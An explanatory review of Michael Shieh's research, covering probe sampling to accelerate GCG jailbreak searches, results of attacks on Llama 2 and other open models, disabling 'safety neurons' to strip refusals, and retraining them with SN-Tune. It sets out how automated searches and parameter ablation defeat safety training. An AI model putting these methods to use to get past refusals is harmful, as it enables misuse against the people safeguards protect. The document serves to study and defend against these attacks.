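# Michael Shieh's research on jailbreaks, red-teaming and the safety training of language models

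## Shieh's career and his work on training and reasoning methods

Michael Qizhe Shieh is an assistant professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He works on language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to produce new text. Developers train most of these models to refuse harmful requests, and part of Shieh's research since 2024 concerns how that training fails and how developers might repair it. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024), he and his colleagues introduced probe sampling, a faster way to search for prompts that defeat a model's refusals. A 2025 paper examines "safety neurons", the parameters most involved in handling harmful requests, and studies from 2026 test agents, language models that act through tools such as email and files. His earlier papers are about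 learning from unlabelled data and getting models to reason more reliably.

### Career and public record

Shieh received his bachelor's degree in 2016 from the ACM Class, an honours computer science programme at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He then took a master's degree (2018) and a PhD in machine learning (2020) at Carnegie Mellon University. These dates come from his official biography at the National University of Singapore, which also mentions two years of research at Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind. His homepage, *Michael Qizhe Shieh*, adds that he was a student researcher there and worked with Quoc Le and Thang Luong. His time at Google therefore overlapped with his studies, and a paper from April 2019 lists him at both Google and Carnegie Mellon. He also contributed to RACE, an early large benchmark for reading comprehension, and has served as an area chair, a senior role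 in peer review, for the main machine learning conferences.

His Chinese name is 谢其哲, which older papers spell Qizhe Xie, as in Mandarin. His homepage explains that he now publishes as Michael Qizhe Shieh because people who do not speak Mandarin find it easier to pronounce. He made the change gradually, signing a May 2023 paper as Michael Qizhe Xie and a May 2024 paper as Michael Shieh. Finding all his work requires searching for each of these names. Yuxi Xie, the first author of two NUS papers on reasoning, is a different person.

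Web and news searches in December 2026 found no interview, talk or essay in which Shieh discusses AI risk. A research group page at the National University of Singapore lists his interests as the architecture, evaluation, training objectives and reasoning of language models, and does not mention safety. Readers therefore have to infer his views on AI risk from papers he co-wrote, in which his own share of the conclusions is usually unclear.

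### Basic terms

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Developers may show the model examples of good refusals, or reward the replies that human raters prefer. Many papers call this "safety alignment" or just "alignment", a word that also has wider meanings. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. It may be role-play, or a string of odd characters that an automated search has found. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

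The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the model complies with the harmful request. The cheapest way to judge each attempt is to search the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count every reply without one as a success.

Searching replies for refusal phrases can misjudge how often an attack succeeds. Suppose a café trains its ordering assistant never to reveal its lemon cake recipe, and a tester sends 100 prompts meant to extract it. Sixty replies contain no refusal phrase, of which 20 give the real recipe, 25 give a made-up one and 15 discuss opening hours. The word search gives an attack success rate of 60%, although the recipe leaked in only 20% of the attempts. It can also miss a leak by counting a reply as a refusal if it begins "I'm sorry your last cake sank" and then lists the true ingredients. The size of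 the error varies from attack to attack, since some attacks make a model's output incoherent and others don't. Comparing two success rates therefore makes sense only if the same judge produced both, and even then the judge may overcount successes for one kind of attack.

### Learning from unlabelled data

Four of Shieh's papers on training and reasoning, published between 2019 and 2024, are now of historical interest, and their scores are long out of date. In 2026 developers still train models on labels and reasoning that other models generate, but they work with far stronger models and rely heavily on large-scale reinforcement learning.

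The first two papers address the shortage of labelled training data. An image classifier, for example, learns from pictures that people have labelled "dog" or "truck". Labelling takes work, but unlabelled pictures are plentiful, so semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019), with Shieh as first author under his earlier name, improved one such approach, consistency training. This approach is based on the idea that a small change to an input shouldn't change the answer. The model is trained to give an altered copy of an unlabelled example the same prediction as the original, which doesn't require knowing the correct label.

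Averaged over many examples, training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log p(y₁ | x₁) + λ · CE( p̃(y | x₂), p(y | x̂₂) )

Here x₁ is a labelled example with the correct label y₁, x₂ is an unlabelled example and x̂₂ is its altered copy. CE stands for cross-entropy, which grows as the second prediction moves away from the first. The weight λ was 1 in most of the experiments. The tilde marks a frozen copy of the model, so training moves the prediction for the altered example towards the prediction for the original, not the reverse. For some tasks the authors also left out unlabelled examples on which the model's confidence was low.

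Earlier methods mostly altered inputs with simple noise, such as small random changes to pixels. Xie and colleagues argued that the quality of the alteration matters a great deal. For images they used RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations from a standard image library. For text they used back-translation, which paraphrases an English sentence by translating it into French and back. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error rate with 4,000 labels was 10.94% when they only cropped and flipped the images and 4.32% when they used RandAugment. RandAugment also did better in ordinary supervised training with 50,000 labels, lowering the error rate from 5.36% to 4.23%. This suggests that alterations that work well on labelled data will also work well on unlabelled data.

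The paper also gives a theoretical explanation, which treats every possible example as a point and joins two points if an alteration can turn one into the other. If alterations never change the true label, a single label can spread through a connected cluster. With m labelled examples, the chance that a new example lands in a cluster without any label is Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ, where Pᵢ is the probability that a labelled example falls in cluster i. Richer alterations join more points, which leaves fewer clusters and lowers the number of labels needed. The explanation depends heavily on the assumption that alterations preserve the true label. If back-translation dropped the word "not" from a film review, for example, the altered review would spread the wrong label.

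The best-known result concerns film reviews from the website IMDb. With 20 labelled reviews, the method reached an error rate of 4.20%, against 4.32% for an earlier system trained on 25,000. The result also depended on pretraining. The researchers started from BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of text, and trained it further on unlabelled reviews. Without consistency training, that model had an error rate of 6.50%. A model that started from random parameters had an error rate of 25.23% with consistency training and 43.27% without it. On harder tasks, the method did not match training on the full set of labels. For five-star Yelp ratings, its error rate was 32.08% with 2,500 labels, while BERT with all 650,000 labels reached 29.32%.

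On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, consistency training helped more when fewer labels were available. With a tenth of the labels, it raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78%. With all the labels and 1.3 million extra unlabelled images, it raised accuracy from 78.43% to 79.05%.

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) reported a larger gain on the full set with a different procedure. Shieh was again the first author. The team trained a "teacher" network on the labelled ImageNet pictures and had it label pictures from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images, whose existing labels they ignored. After filtering and balancing the classes, they had 130 million pictures, 81 million of them distinct. They then trained a "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, on both the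 human labels and the teacher's labels. The student became the next teacher, and the team ran three rounds.

The teacher labelled clean images with its whole network active. The student learned to reproduce those labels from images that RandAugment had distorted, while the training procedure randomly switched off parts of its network. The noise in the title refers to this distortion and random switching. Without noise, a student that matched its teacher exactly would have nothing more to learn from the teacher. Tests on a smaller network support this reasoning. Accuracy was 84.0% with labelled data alone, 85.1% with the full method, and 84.3% without the noise on unlabelled images.

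The final network classified 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The same network reached 85.5% without the method, and the previous best system, which had used 3.5 billion tagged Instagram images, reached 86.4%.

The researchers then tested two different kinds of robustness. The first is robustness to natural corruption, such as fog, blur or rotation, which isn't aimed at a model's weaknesses. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P contain pictures altered in these ways, while ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that were very hard for earlier models to classify. The second is robustness to an attacker, who computes changes that will make a particular model fail. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack does this by repeatedly calculating which small change to each pixel will increase the model's error, and applying it.

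| Test | Measure | Same network without the method | With Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | accuracy (higher is better) | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| ImageNet-C | mean corruption error (lower is better) | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet-P | mean flip rate (lower is better) | 23.7 | 12.2 |
| PGD attack, 10 steps, ε = 16 | accuracy (higher is better) | 1.1% | 4.4% |

Noisy Student greatly improved robustness to natural corruption, although Xie and colleagues had not designed it to do so. They point out that some of the improvement on ImageNet-C may come from overlap with RandAugment, which also changes brightness, contrast and sharpness. Noisy Student helped noticeably against a weak single-step attack, but the improved network still misclassified more than 95% of the images under the ten-step attack. Xie and colleagues caution that their high image resolution makes these attack results hard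 to compare with other work.

Similarly, a language model may refuse harmful requests in many ordinary wordings but still comply with a prompt that a program has optimised to overcome its refusals.

### Scoring and searching reasoning steps

At NUS, Shieh began studying how language models work through problems. A model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer tends to solve more problems, but one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong. In *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (2023), Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues added a check at every step. Yuxi Xie was the first author, and Shieh was one of three advisers with equal credit.

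The method keeps a small number k of partial solutions, or beams, and draws n possible next steps for each. The same model then receives a second prompt, a multiple-choice question about whether the new step is correct. The probability it assigns to the answer "correct" becomes the step's confidence score, C. A partial solution's overall score E combines this with P, the probability of the model writing that step in the first place:

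E = product over all steps of P^λ · C^(1−λ)

The authors set λ to 0.5, which weights both parts equally. The method then draws k of the nk candidates to continue with, each with a probability proportional to exp(E/τ). It picks the top scorers nearly every time when the temperature τ is low, and weaker candidates more often as τ rises. The authors lowered τ from step to step to keep random choices from accumulating over a long solution.

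Most of the experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 85.5%. The comparison was with self-consistency, which samples many solutions and takes the most common answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 64.2%, and on StrategyQA, which asks general-knowledge questions that need several steps, from 73.2% to 77.2%. (The abstract gives these gains as 6.34%, 9.56% and 5.46%, which are proportions of the baseline scores and not percentage points.)

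The GSM8K gain took about 550,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, compared with 7,400 for self-consistency. Xie and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods at similar token counts, using Llama-2, an open model. Their method solved 46.1% of the GSM8K problems with 12,600 tokens, and self-consistency solved 41.8% with 13,900. On the two commonsense tests in that comparison, their method did slightly worse, at 70.6% against 71.0% and 74.0% against 74.4%. With Codex, the gain on GSM8K was greatest for the longest solutions, at 9.78 points, compared with 5.49 for the shortest.

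Self-evaluation has an obvious weakness, because a model may give its own mistakes high scores. One StrategyQA question asks whether the Norse goddess Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The expected answer is yes, since Freya is a goddess of both war and love. The model gave high confidence scores to a chain of steps which reasoned that the answer must be no because Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek. The authors acknowledge that a wrong solution can look logical and score well.

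Beam search of this kind leaves the model unchanged, and every new question requires a full search. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) instead used search to produce training data. Yuxi Xie was again the first author, and Shieh was the last of seven.

Monte Carlo tree search is the look-ahead method in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. In the NUS version, each point in the tree is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step. The search follows branches that have a high estimated value or that it has seldom visited, adds new steps from the model when it reaches the end of a branch, and continues to a final answer. It then passes the result back up the tree, so that the value of each step, Q, reflects what came after it. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer or −1 for a wrong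 one, plus the model's own rating of its confidence in the steps, obtained much as in the 2023 paper.

At each depth of the finished tree, the step with the highest Q becomes the preferred example and the step with the lowest Q the rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard training method, then makes the preferred step more probable relative to the rejected one, using a reference copy of the model as the baseline. Because the search can rank steps wrongly, the authors give some weight to the opposite ranking:

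α = 1 / (N(preferred) / N(rejected) + 1)

N is the number of times the search visited each step. If it visited the preferred step three times as often as the rejected one, α is 0.25, and training treats the ranking as 75% reliable. The updated model then runs the next search, and the cycle repeats.

The paper gives a theoretical reason for running a new search each time. If the training pairs come from a fixed source, and the current model often gives a wrong answer that this source almost never produces, the data will probably never include that mistake and training cannot correct it. If the latest model supplies the pairs, its most common mistakes appear in the data. The paper includes a proof that, in an idealised setting with n possible wrong answers, slightly more than n rounds of perfect training leave only the right answer. In real training, however, accuracy on the validation questions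 rose and dipped in cycles.

The experiments started from Mistral-7B, a small open model that the researchers had first trained on mathematics and coding problems. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 80.7% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 32.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The abstract gives higher figures, 81.8% and 34.7%, which come from runs where the search could also use reference solutions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 76.4%, compared with 73.9% for direct training on the answers. On CommonsenseQA, direct training scored higher, with 79.3% against 74.8%.

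The tree's contribution is less certain for mathematics. A simpler variant that compared whole solutions, with no tree, reached 32.9% on MATH, slightly more than the full method reached without reference solutions. Sampling many answers from the model and taking the majority answer scored above 35%. On a scale where 50 is chance, the model's self-evaluation scored 76.6 at telling right from wrong on MATH when the evaluation prompt contained an example answer, and 48.1 when it did not. The self-evaluation was therefore of little use on hard problems unless someone supplied the answer, which is a serious limit for a method meant to let a model improve itself.

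Xie and colleagues present their method as a way to "enhance LLM alignment". In this paper, alignment means fitting the model to preference labels that mark which steps led towards the right answer to a mathematics or science question, rather than teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The main experiments cover arithmetic and commonsense reasoning, and they neither test the model on harmful requests nor measure an attack success rate. DPO would work in the same way on pairs where the preferred reply is a refusal, but Xie and colleagues trained on no such pairs, and a better score on GSM8K does not show whether the model became more or less willing to answer a harmful request.

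## Automated jailbreak search on open models

A program can search for jailbreaks automatically, but the search is slow because a large language model has to score every candidate prompt. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Shieh's group set out to make it faster. They argued that slow searches had kept researchers from fully exploring how safety training fails. Yiran Zhao was the first of the paper's seven authors, and Shieh was the last and one of two corresponding authors.

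The search they sped up, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. It tries many small changes to a text that accompanies a harmful request and keeps whichever change most raises the probability of a compliant answer.

### Filtering candidates with a small model

Probe sampling can filter prompt candidates of any kind. Suppose a program is looking for the instruction that best helps a large model solve school mathematics problems, and it has 512 candidate wordings. Trying them all on the large model is expensive, so a much smaller model does most of the sorting:

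1. The small model scores all 512 candidates.
2. The large model scores a random sample of 32.
3. The program compares how the two models rank those 32, which gives an agreement score, α. A score of 1 means that the rankings are identical.
4. The program keeps the candidates that the small model scored best. The higher the agreement, the fewer it keeps.
5. The large model scores the candidates that remain, and the program picks the best of all those the large model has scored.

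Step 4 keeps (1 − α) × 512 / 8 candidates. In the jailbreak experiments the small model was usually GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and α averaged 0.45. At that level the filter keeps about 35 candidates. With the sample of 32, the large model makes about 67 evaluations per round instead of 512. The running time falls by less than this, because the small model still scores every candidate.

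The agreement score needs some care, because the formula printed in the paper differs from the one in its code. The printed version is

α = 1 − 3Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

where k is the size of the sample and d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Spearman's ρ, the usual measure of rank agreement, has a 6 in place of the 3, so the printed α equals (1 + ρ)/2. On that reading, an average of 0.45 would mean a ρ of −0.1, or practically no agreement, and GPT-2 would be little better than a random filter. However, the paper's pseudocode and the code in its appendix both compute plain ρ, for which 0.45 means moderate agreement. If the reported averages come from that code, GPT-2 is a rough but useful guide to the large model's ranking.

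In tests on harmless tasks, probe sampling also saved a lot of time and made little difference to the quality of the prompts. It was applied to Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a method that generates candidate instructions and keeps the one that works best. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probe sampling cut APE's processing time from 431.8 to 192.3 seconds. Accuracy was 21.3% without probe sampling and 22.4% with it, compared with 20.4% with no prompt search. On two other benchmarks, the search ran 1.8 and 3 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points on each.

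### Results on Llama 2

The main jailbreak experiments used Llama2-7b-Chat, an open, safety-trained model from Meta, and 100 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection. The experiments also tested simulated annealing, a general search technique that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

| Search method | Attack success rate | Seconds per round | Speed relative to GCG |
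|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69% | 9.2 | 1 |
| GCG with annealing | 68% | 2.7 | 3.4 times |
| Probe sampling | 81% | 2.6 | 3.5 times |
| Probe sampling with annealing | 74% | 1.6 | 5.6 times |

The speed-up of "up to 5.6 times" in the abstract includes the effect of annealing, which alone made the search 3.4 times as fast. Adding probe sampling to the annealed search made it about 1.7 times as fast. On Vicuna, another open model, plain GCG succeeded on 99% of the requests, so there was almost no room to improve the success rate, but probe sampling roughly halved the time.

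The method works only on open models because the search needs the target's parameters, but the prompts it finds can work on other models. Of the prompts optimised against Llama 2, 83% of those found with probe sampling and 86% of those found with plain GCG succeeded on Mistral-7B. All these figures come from searching replies for refusal phrases, so they may count incoherent or useless answers as successes. The target models date from 2023, and their success rates are weak evidence about models released since.

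### Why the success rate rose

Using a weaker model to filter out candidates can improve the search, although it might be expected to make it worse. The authors suggest that the filter adds randomness, which may help a search that otherwise always takes the best immediate step. In support, they cite tests on a separate validation set of 100 AdvBench requests, where plain GCG scored 66%. The filter worked best when it kept a moderate number of candidates, with success rates of 60% at about 4 candidates, 85% at about 35 and 79% at about 280.

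Other results in the paper count against this explanation. Annealing also adds randomness, yet it barely changed GCG's success rate. In one validation test, the authors enlarged the sample until the large model scored all 512 candidates, so the filter could no longer affect the choice. By the paper's description, the program should then have picked the same candidate as plain GCG in every round, but its success rate was 87%, 21 points above plain GCG's. An unreported difference between the two programs might explain this, or success may vary a lot from run to run. It is hard to tell because the paper gives a single success rate for each setting and no error bars.

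Adding the filter to AutoDAN, a different jailbreak search that produces more natural text, also brought no clear gain in success rate. With the filter, the two versions of AutoDAN ran 2.3 and 2.5 times as fast, while their success rates moved from 56.2% to 55.9% and from 60.8% to 62.1%. The evidence that filtering speeds up the search is therefore much better than the evidence that it finds more jailbreaks.

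A comparison of seven small models raises a further question, about what the agreement score measures. If agreement with the large model made a good filter, the small models with higher scores should have found more jailbreaks. On the validation set the reverse was true at both ends of the range:

| Small model | Parameters | Mean agreement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 91% |
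| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.45 | 85% |
| BART | 406 million | 0.46 | 76% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.51 | 81% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.52 | 72% |
| Phi | 1.3 billion | 0.52 | 82% |
| Flan-T5 | 248 million | 0.61 | 57% |

The correlation between agreement and success is about −0.86, but it depends heavily on Sheared-LLaMA and Flan-T5 and is weak among the other five models. The authors write that all the alternatives still beat the 66% baseline, but Flan-T5 does not.

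Part of the pattern could come from the filter, which keeps fewer candidates when agreement is higher. It kept about 25 on average with Flan-T5 and about 42 with Sheared-LLaMA. But GPT-2 reached 60% even when the filter kept only about 4, so the number of candidates kept can't fully explain Flan-T5's 57%.

Another possibility, which the authors do not test, is that the score measures agreement on the wrong candidates. It covers the whole ranking, while the search needs only the best candidate. If a small model ranks ten candidates in the same order as the large model, except that it puts the best one sixth, Spearman's ρ is still 0.82, but a filter that keeps the top five discards the best candidate. The authors attribute Sheared-LLaMA's success to its being a cut-down version of Llama 2. If they are right, the agreement score misses the kind of similarity that makes a small model useful,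 and the method relies most on the least useful small model.

Adjusting the filter from round to round may still be worthwhile for any one small model. With GPT-2, the adaptive filter reached 85%, while four fixed-size filters reached 70% to 81%. But these gaps are smaller than the unexplained 21 points, so they are weak evidence.

### The case for publishing a faster attack

The authors defend publication by arguing that a faster search helps researchers study how to make models safer. They also say they knew of no existing model that could use the algorithm to do real-world harm that would otherwise be impossible.

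The time saved matters more to a researcher than to someone who wants a single harmful answer. At the speeds reported for Llama 2, a full-length search for one request would take about 77 minutes with plain GCG and 22 minutes with probe sampling. Probe sampling therefore saves an attacker with one request less than an hour, but it saves a researcher who tests 100 requests on one processor nearly four days, which leaves time to repeat the test on a repaired model.

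The claim about real-world harm was reasonable for the small open models in the paper, but a successful jailbreak of a newer model can do far more damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across a wide range of well-defended targets, without step-by-step human direction. Outsiders cannot run probe sampling directly on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI does not release its parameters. An argument for publishing attacks on such models would still have to rest on the benefit to defenders rather than on the models being too weak to cause harm.

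There is good evidence for that benefit. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers, and reports that attackers which need less computing power let it test more effectively on the same budget. Shieh's group gave a closely similar motive in 2024, although OpenAI uses its own attacker, GPT-Red, and does not credit probe sampling. A company can get this benefit while keeping its attacker private. The stronger argument for publication is that researchers outside the large companies need public methods to check other people's claims. In *Revisiting JBShield*, for example, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted GCG to break a published defence and used what they learned to build a stronger one.

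### How current models withstand jailbreaks

The best-protected models are now much harder to jailbreak than those in the 2024 experiments. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, without the extra safeguards it has in the company's products, using a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models. GPT-6 Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of them, depending on the subject, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused between 5.8% and 59%. This choice of prompts makes the improvement look larger than it would on a neutral set. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the model had not simply memorised the style of its training attacks.

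These prompts were fixed, but a determined attacker keeps adapting. In one part of its automated red-teaming, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, the type of processor Shieh's group used, just to run the model under attack. Its searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and the company then added defences against them. OpenAI thinks every deep-learning model probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without being redesigned. It aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

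Developers also use separate classifiers to block harmful exchanges that a model's own training would let through. Anthropic reports in *next generation constitutional classifiers* that its first generation of these classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

Protection varies widely between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models and their safeguards. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found universal jailbreaks for less than $300 per model. FAR.AI warns that it did not try every known attack and that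 a skilled attacker could do better.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test but refused as few as 5.8% of the prompts in OpenAI's. The two tests used different prompts, so the results are not directly comparable, but much of the protection in FAR.AI's test probably came from the safeguards around the model. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without such safeguards, and its resistance to jailbreaks then depends on its safety training.

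## Locating and retraining the parameters behind refusal

Anyone who downloads an open model can change its parameters as well as attack it with prompts. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that a model's refusals depend on fewer than 1% of its parameters. They switched these parameters off to make safety-trained models comply, and retrained them to make unsafe models refuse. Yiran Zhao, who also led the work on probe sampling, was the first of the six authors, and Shieh was the last and one of two corresponding authors.

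### Finding safety neurons

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in most of the models discussed here. Each layer has an attention part, which relates the words of the text to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Both parts keep their parameters in matrices, or grids of numbers. Zhao and colleagues call a single row or column of such a matrix a neuron. To measure how much a neuron N matters for a query x, they set its parameters to zero and see how far the layer's output moves:

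importance of N for x = ‖ h₋N(x) − h(x) ‖

Here h(x) is the layer's normal output, h₋N(x) is its output with the neuron switched off, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference. Real outputs contain thousands of numbers, but in an example with only two, if the normal output were (3, 4) and switching off a neuron changed it to (3, 1), the neuron's importance would be 3.

A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its importance passes a threshold on every harmful query in a collection, so the rule gets stricter as the collection grows. On Llama3-8B, it selected 8,912 neurons with 10 queries, 2,329 with 200 and 2,314 with 800. Because going beyond 200 made little difference, Zhao and colleagues settled on 200 queries, on subjects such as violent extremism and self-harm.

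The rule uses no harmless queries for comparison. A neuron that the model needs to read any English sentence would matter for all 200 harmful queries, so it would pass. The claim that these neurons serve only safety therefore depends on tests of what a model can still do without them.

### Switching the neurons off

Zhao and colleagues switched off the safety neurons, about 0.5% of all neurons, in three safety-trained models. As a control, they switched off the same number of neurons at random. On Llama2-7B-Chat, the average attack success rate over three sets of plain harmful requests rose from 4.2% to 87.2% with the safety neurons off, compared with 6.0% with random neurons off. Switching off the safety neurons raised the rate from 19.0% to 82.8% on Llama3-8B and from 36.7% to 86.5% on Mistral-7B.

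The models kept most of their abilities. On Llama2, accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, fell from 48.2% to 47.8%, and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 24.8% to 21.9%. The GSM8K result also matters for the attack figures, which come from a search for key phrases that can count gibberish as a success. A model reduced to gibberish could not have solved mathematics problems nearly as well as before.

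The random control shows that the choice of neurons matters a lot, but it is a weak test of whether they are specific to safety, because most randomly chosen neurons probably matter little for anything. A harder test would be to switch off the same number of neurons that pass the same rule on harmless queries, and check whether the model still refuses harmful ones.

In Llama2, 77% of the safety neurons were in the attention part, although it has fewer than half as many parameters as the feed-forward part. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recognising a harmful request depends more on understanding than on stored knowledge, and that understanding happens mostly in the attention part. But their way of measuring importance may have inflated the 77%. To save time, they estimated the importance of many attention neurons from the change in attention weights, and that of feed-forward neurons from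 the change in output, and the two aren't on the same scale.

The early layers mattered most for refusal. Switching off the safety neurons in the first 10 layers nearly eliminated refusals in Llama2 and Mistral, while Llama3 required switching them off in the first 16. When the researchers started at the last layer and worked backwards, the models kept refusing until nearly all the safety neurons were off. But damage to an early layer affects every layer after it, so other abilities might well show the same pattern.

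### Retraining on 50 refusals

If so few parameters control refusal, a developer might strengthen a model's safety by training only those. Safety Neuron Tuning (SN-Tune) does this with 50 documents that each pair a harmful question with a refusal. It trains for one pass at a low learning rate and keeps all other parameters frozen. Training took two minutes each on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, compared with 24 and 23 minutes for circuit breaking, a 2024 method that trains a model to break off harmful outputs.

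The table gives attack success and accuracy in per cent. PAIR is an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies.

| Test | Llama3-8B | with circuit breaking | with SN-Tune | Mistral-7B | with circuit breaking | with SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 30 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 7 | 0 |
| GCG | 74 | 3 | 4 | 88 | 8 | 6 |
| AutoDAN | 82 | 0 | 0 | 91 | 3 | 4 |
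| PAIR | 76 | 9 | 4 | 68 | 22 | 8 |
| *Average attack success* | 65.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 70.8 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| MMLU accuracy | 65.2 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 58.6 | 56.3 | 59.5 |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 73.7 | 74.1 | 74.9 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 63.2 | 64.3 | 69.6 | 43.7 | 42.5 | 44.1 |

Both methods greatly reduce attack success. SN-Tune's lead comes mostly from the PAIR attack, since the two methods are within two points of each other on GCG and AutoDAN.

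Two of the paper's average accuracies don't match the separate accuracy rows, which are safer to use. For Llama3-8B after SN-Tune, the printed average is 68.4%, but the rows average 70.6%. The other error exaggerates SN-Tune's gain on a base version of Mistral, one without instruction or safety training. The printed average before SN-Tune is 62.0%, but the rows average 64.5%, so the gain is 0.9 points rather than 3.4.

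SN-Tune did far better than circuit breaking on base models. On the base version of Llama2-7B, it cut attack success from 98.8% to 5.3%, while circuit breaking cut it to 90.5%. However, circuit breaking seems to have had only a few training documents in this comparison, and it normally uses about 4,000. The result is also a little puzzling, because Zhao and colleagues mention no change to their search for safety neurons on base models. If they ran the search on the base models themselves, it selected "safety neurons" in models that complied with almost every harmful request and so had little refusal to locate.

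It is unclear how strong the attacks were. GCG and AutoDAN tailor their prompts to one model, so prompts written against the original model may fail on a retrained one just because its parameters have changed. Zhao and colleagues used the attacks from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming toolkit, but don't state whether they searched for new prompts after retraining. If they reused old prompts, the low figures are weak evidence that the retrained model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

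They also did not measure over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests that sound dangerous. The risk is particularly high with SN-Tune because all 50 of its training examples end in a refusal. When the researchers trained Llama2's base version for ten rounds instead of one, both attack success and the model's score on the ability tests fell to zero. An attack counts as failed only if the reply contains a refusal phrase, so every reply to an attack must have contained one. The model had probably learned to refuse everything, including arithmetic. The MMLU and GSM8K scores rule out such broad refusal after one round, but neither test contains questions that sound harmful.

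The public benchmark XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

Training on harmless requests as well as harmful ones can help discourage over-refusal. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers, and trained only the neurons whose activity best distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Average attack success on text-only open models fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks.

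SN-Tune also lacks the control that made the switching-off test persuasive. Zhao and colleagues did not retrain an equal number of random neurons on the same refusals, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from choosing the right neurons and how much from the training data. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for a related method in *Who Transfers Safety?*. On Llama3.1-8B, attack success on a multilingual set of harmful requests was 30.2% before training, 5.2% after retraining random neurons and 0.2% after retraining the selected ones. Retraining random neurons therefore achieved about five sixths of the improvement. On Qwen3-8B, it achieved less than half, with rates of 15.6%, 9.6% and 1.1%. Selecting neurons helps, but retraining almost any small set of them on refusals can make a model considerably safer.

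### Losing safety through ordinary fine-tuning

Users often train an open model further on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even if the data are harmless. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B-Chat on the GSM8K training problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 16.8% to 26.5%, but the attack success rate rose from 0% to 41%. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate rose from 36% to 79%.

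Their explanation is that some safety neurons are also "foundation neurons", which the model needs to process any kind of text. Learning arithmetic changes these neurons and damages refusal as a side effect. They looked for foundation neurons by applying the same detection rule to Wikipedia articles. Robust Safety Neuron Tuning (RSN-Tune) then trains the model to refuse by changing only the safety neurons that this search did not identify, in the hope that later fine-tuning will not change them.

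| Preparation before GSM8K fine-tuning | Llama2: attack success | Llama2: GSM8K accuracy | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 26.5% | 79% | 63.4% |
| SN-Tune | 38% | 27.2% | 72% | 61.8% |
| RSN-Tune | 26% | 26.2% | 41% | 63.2% |

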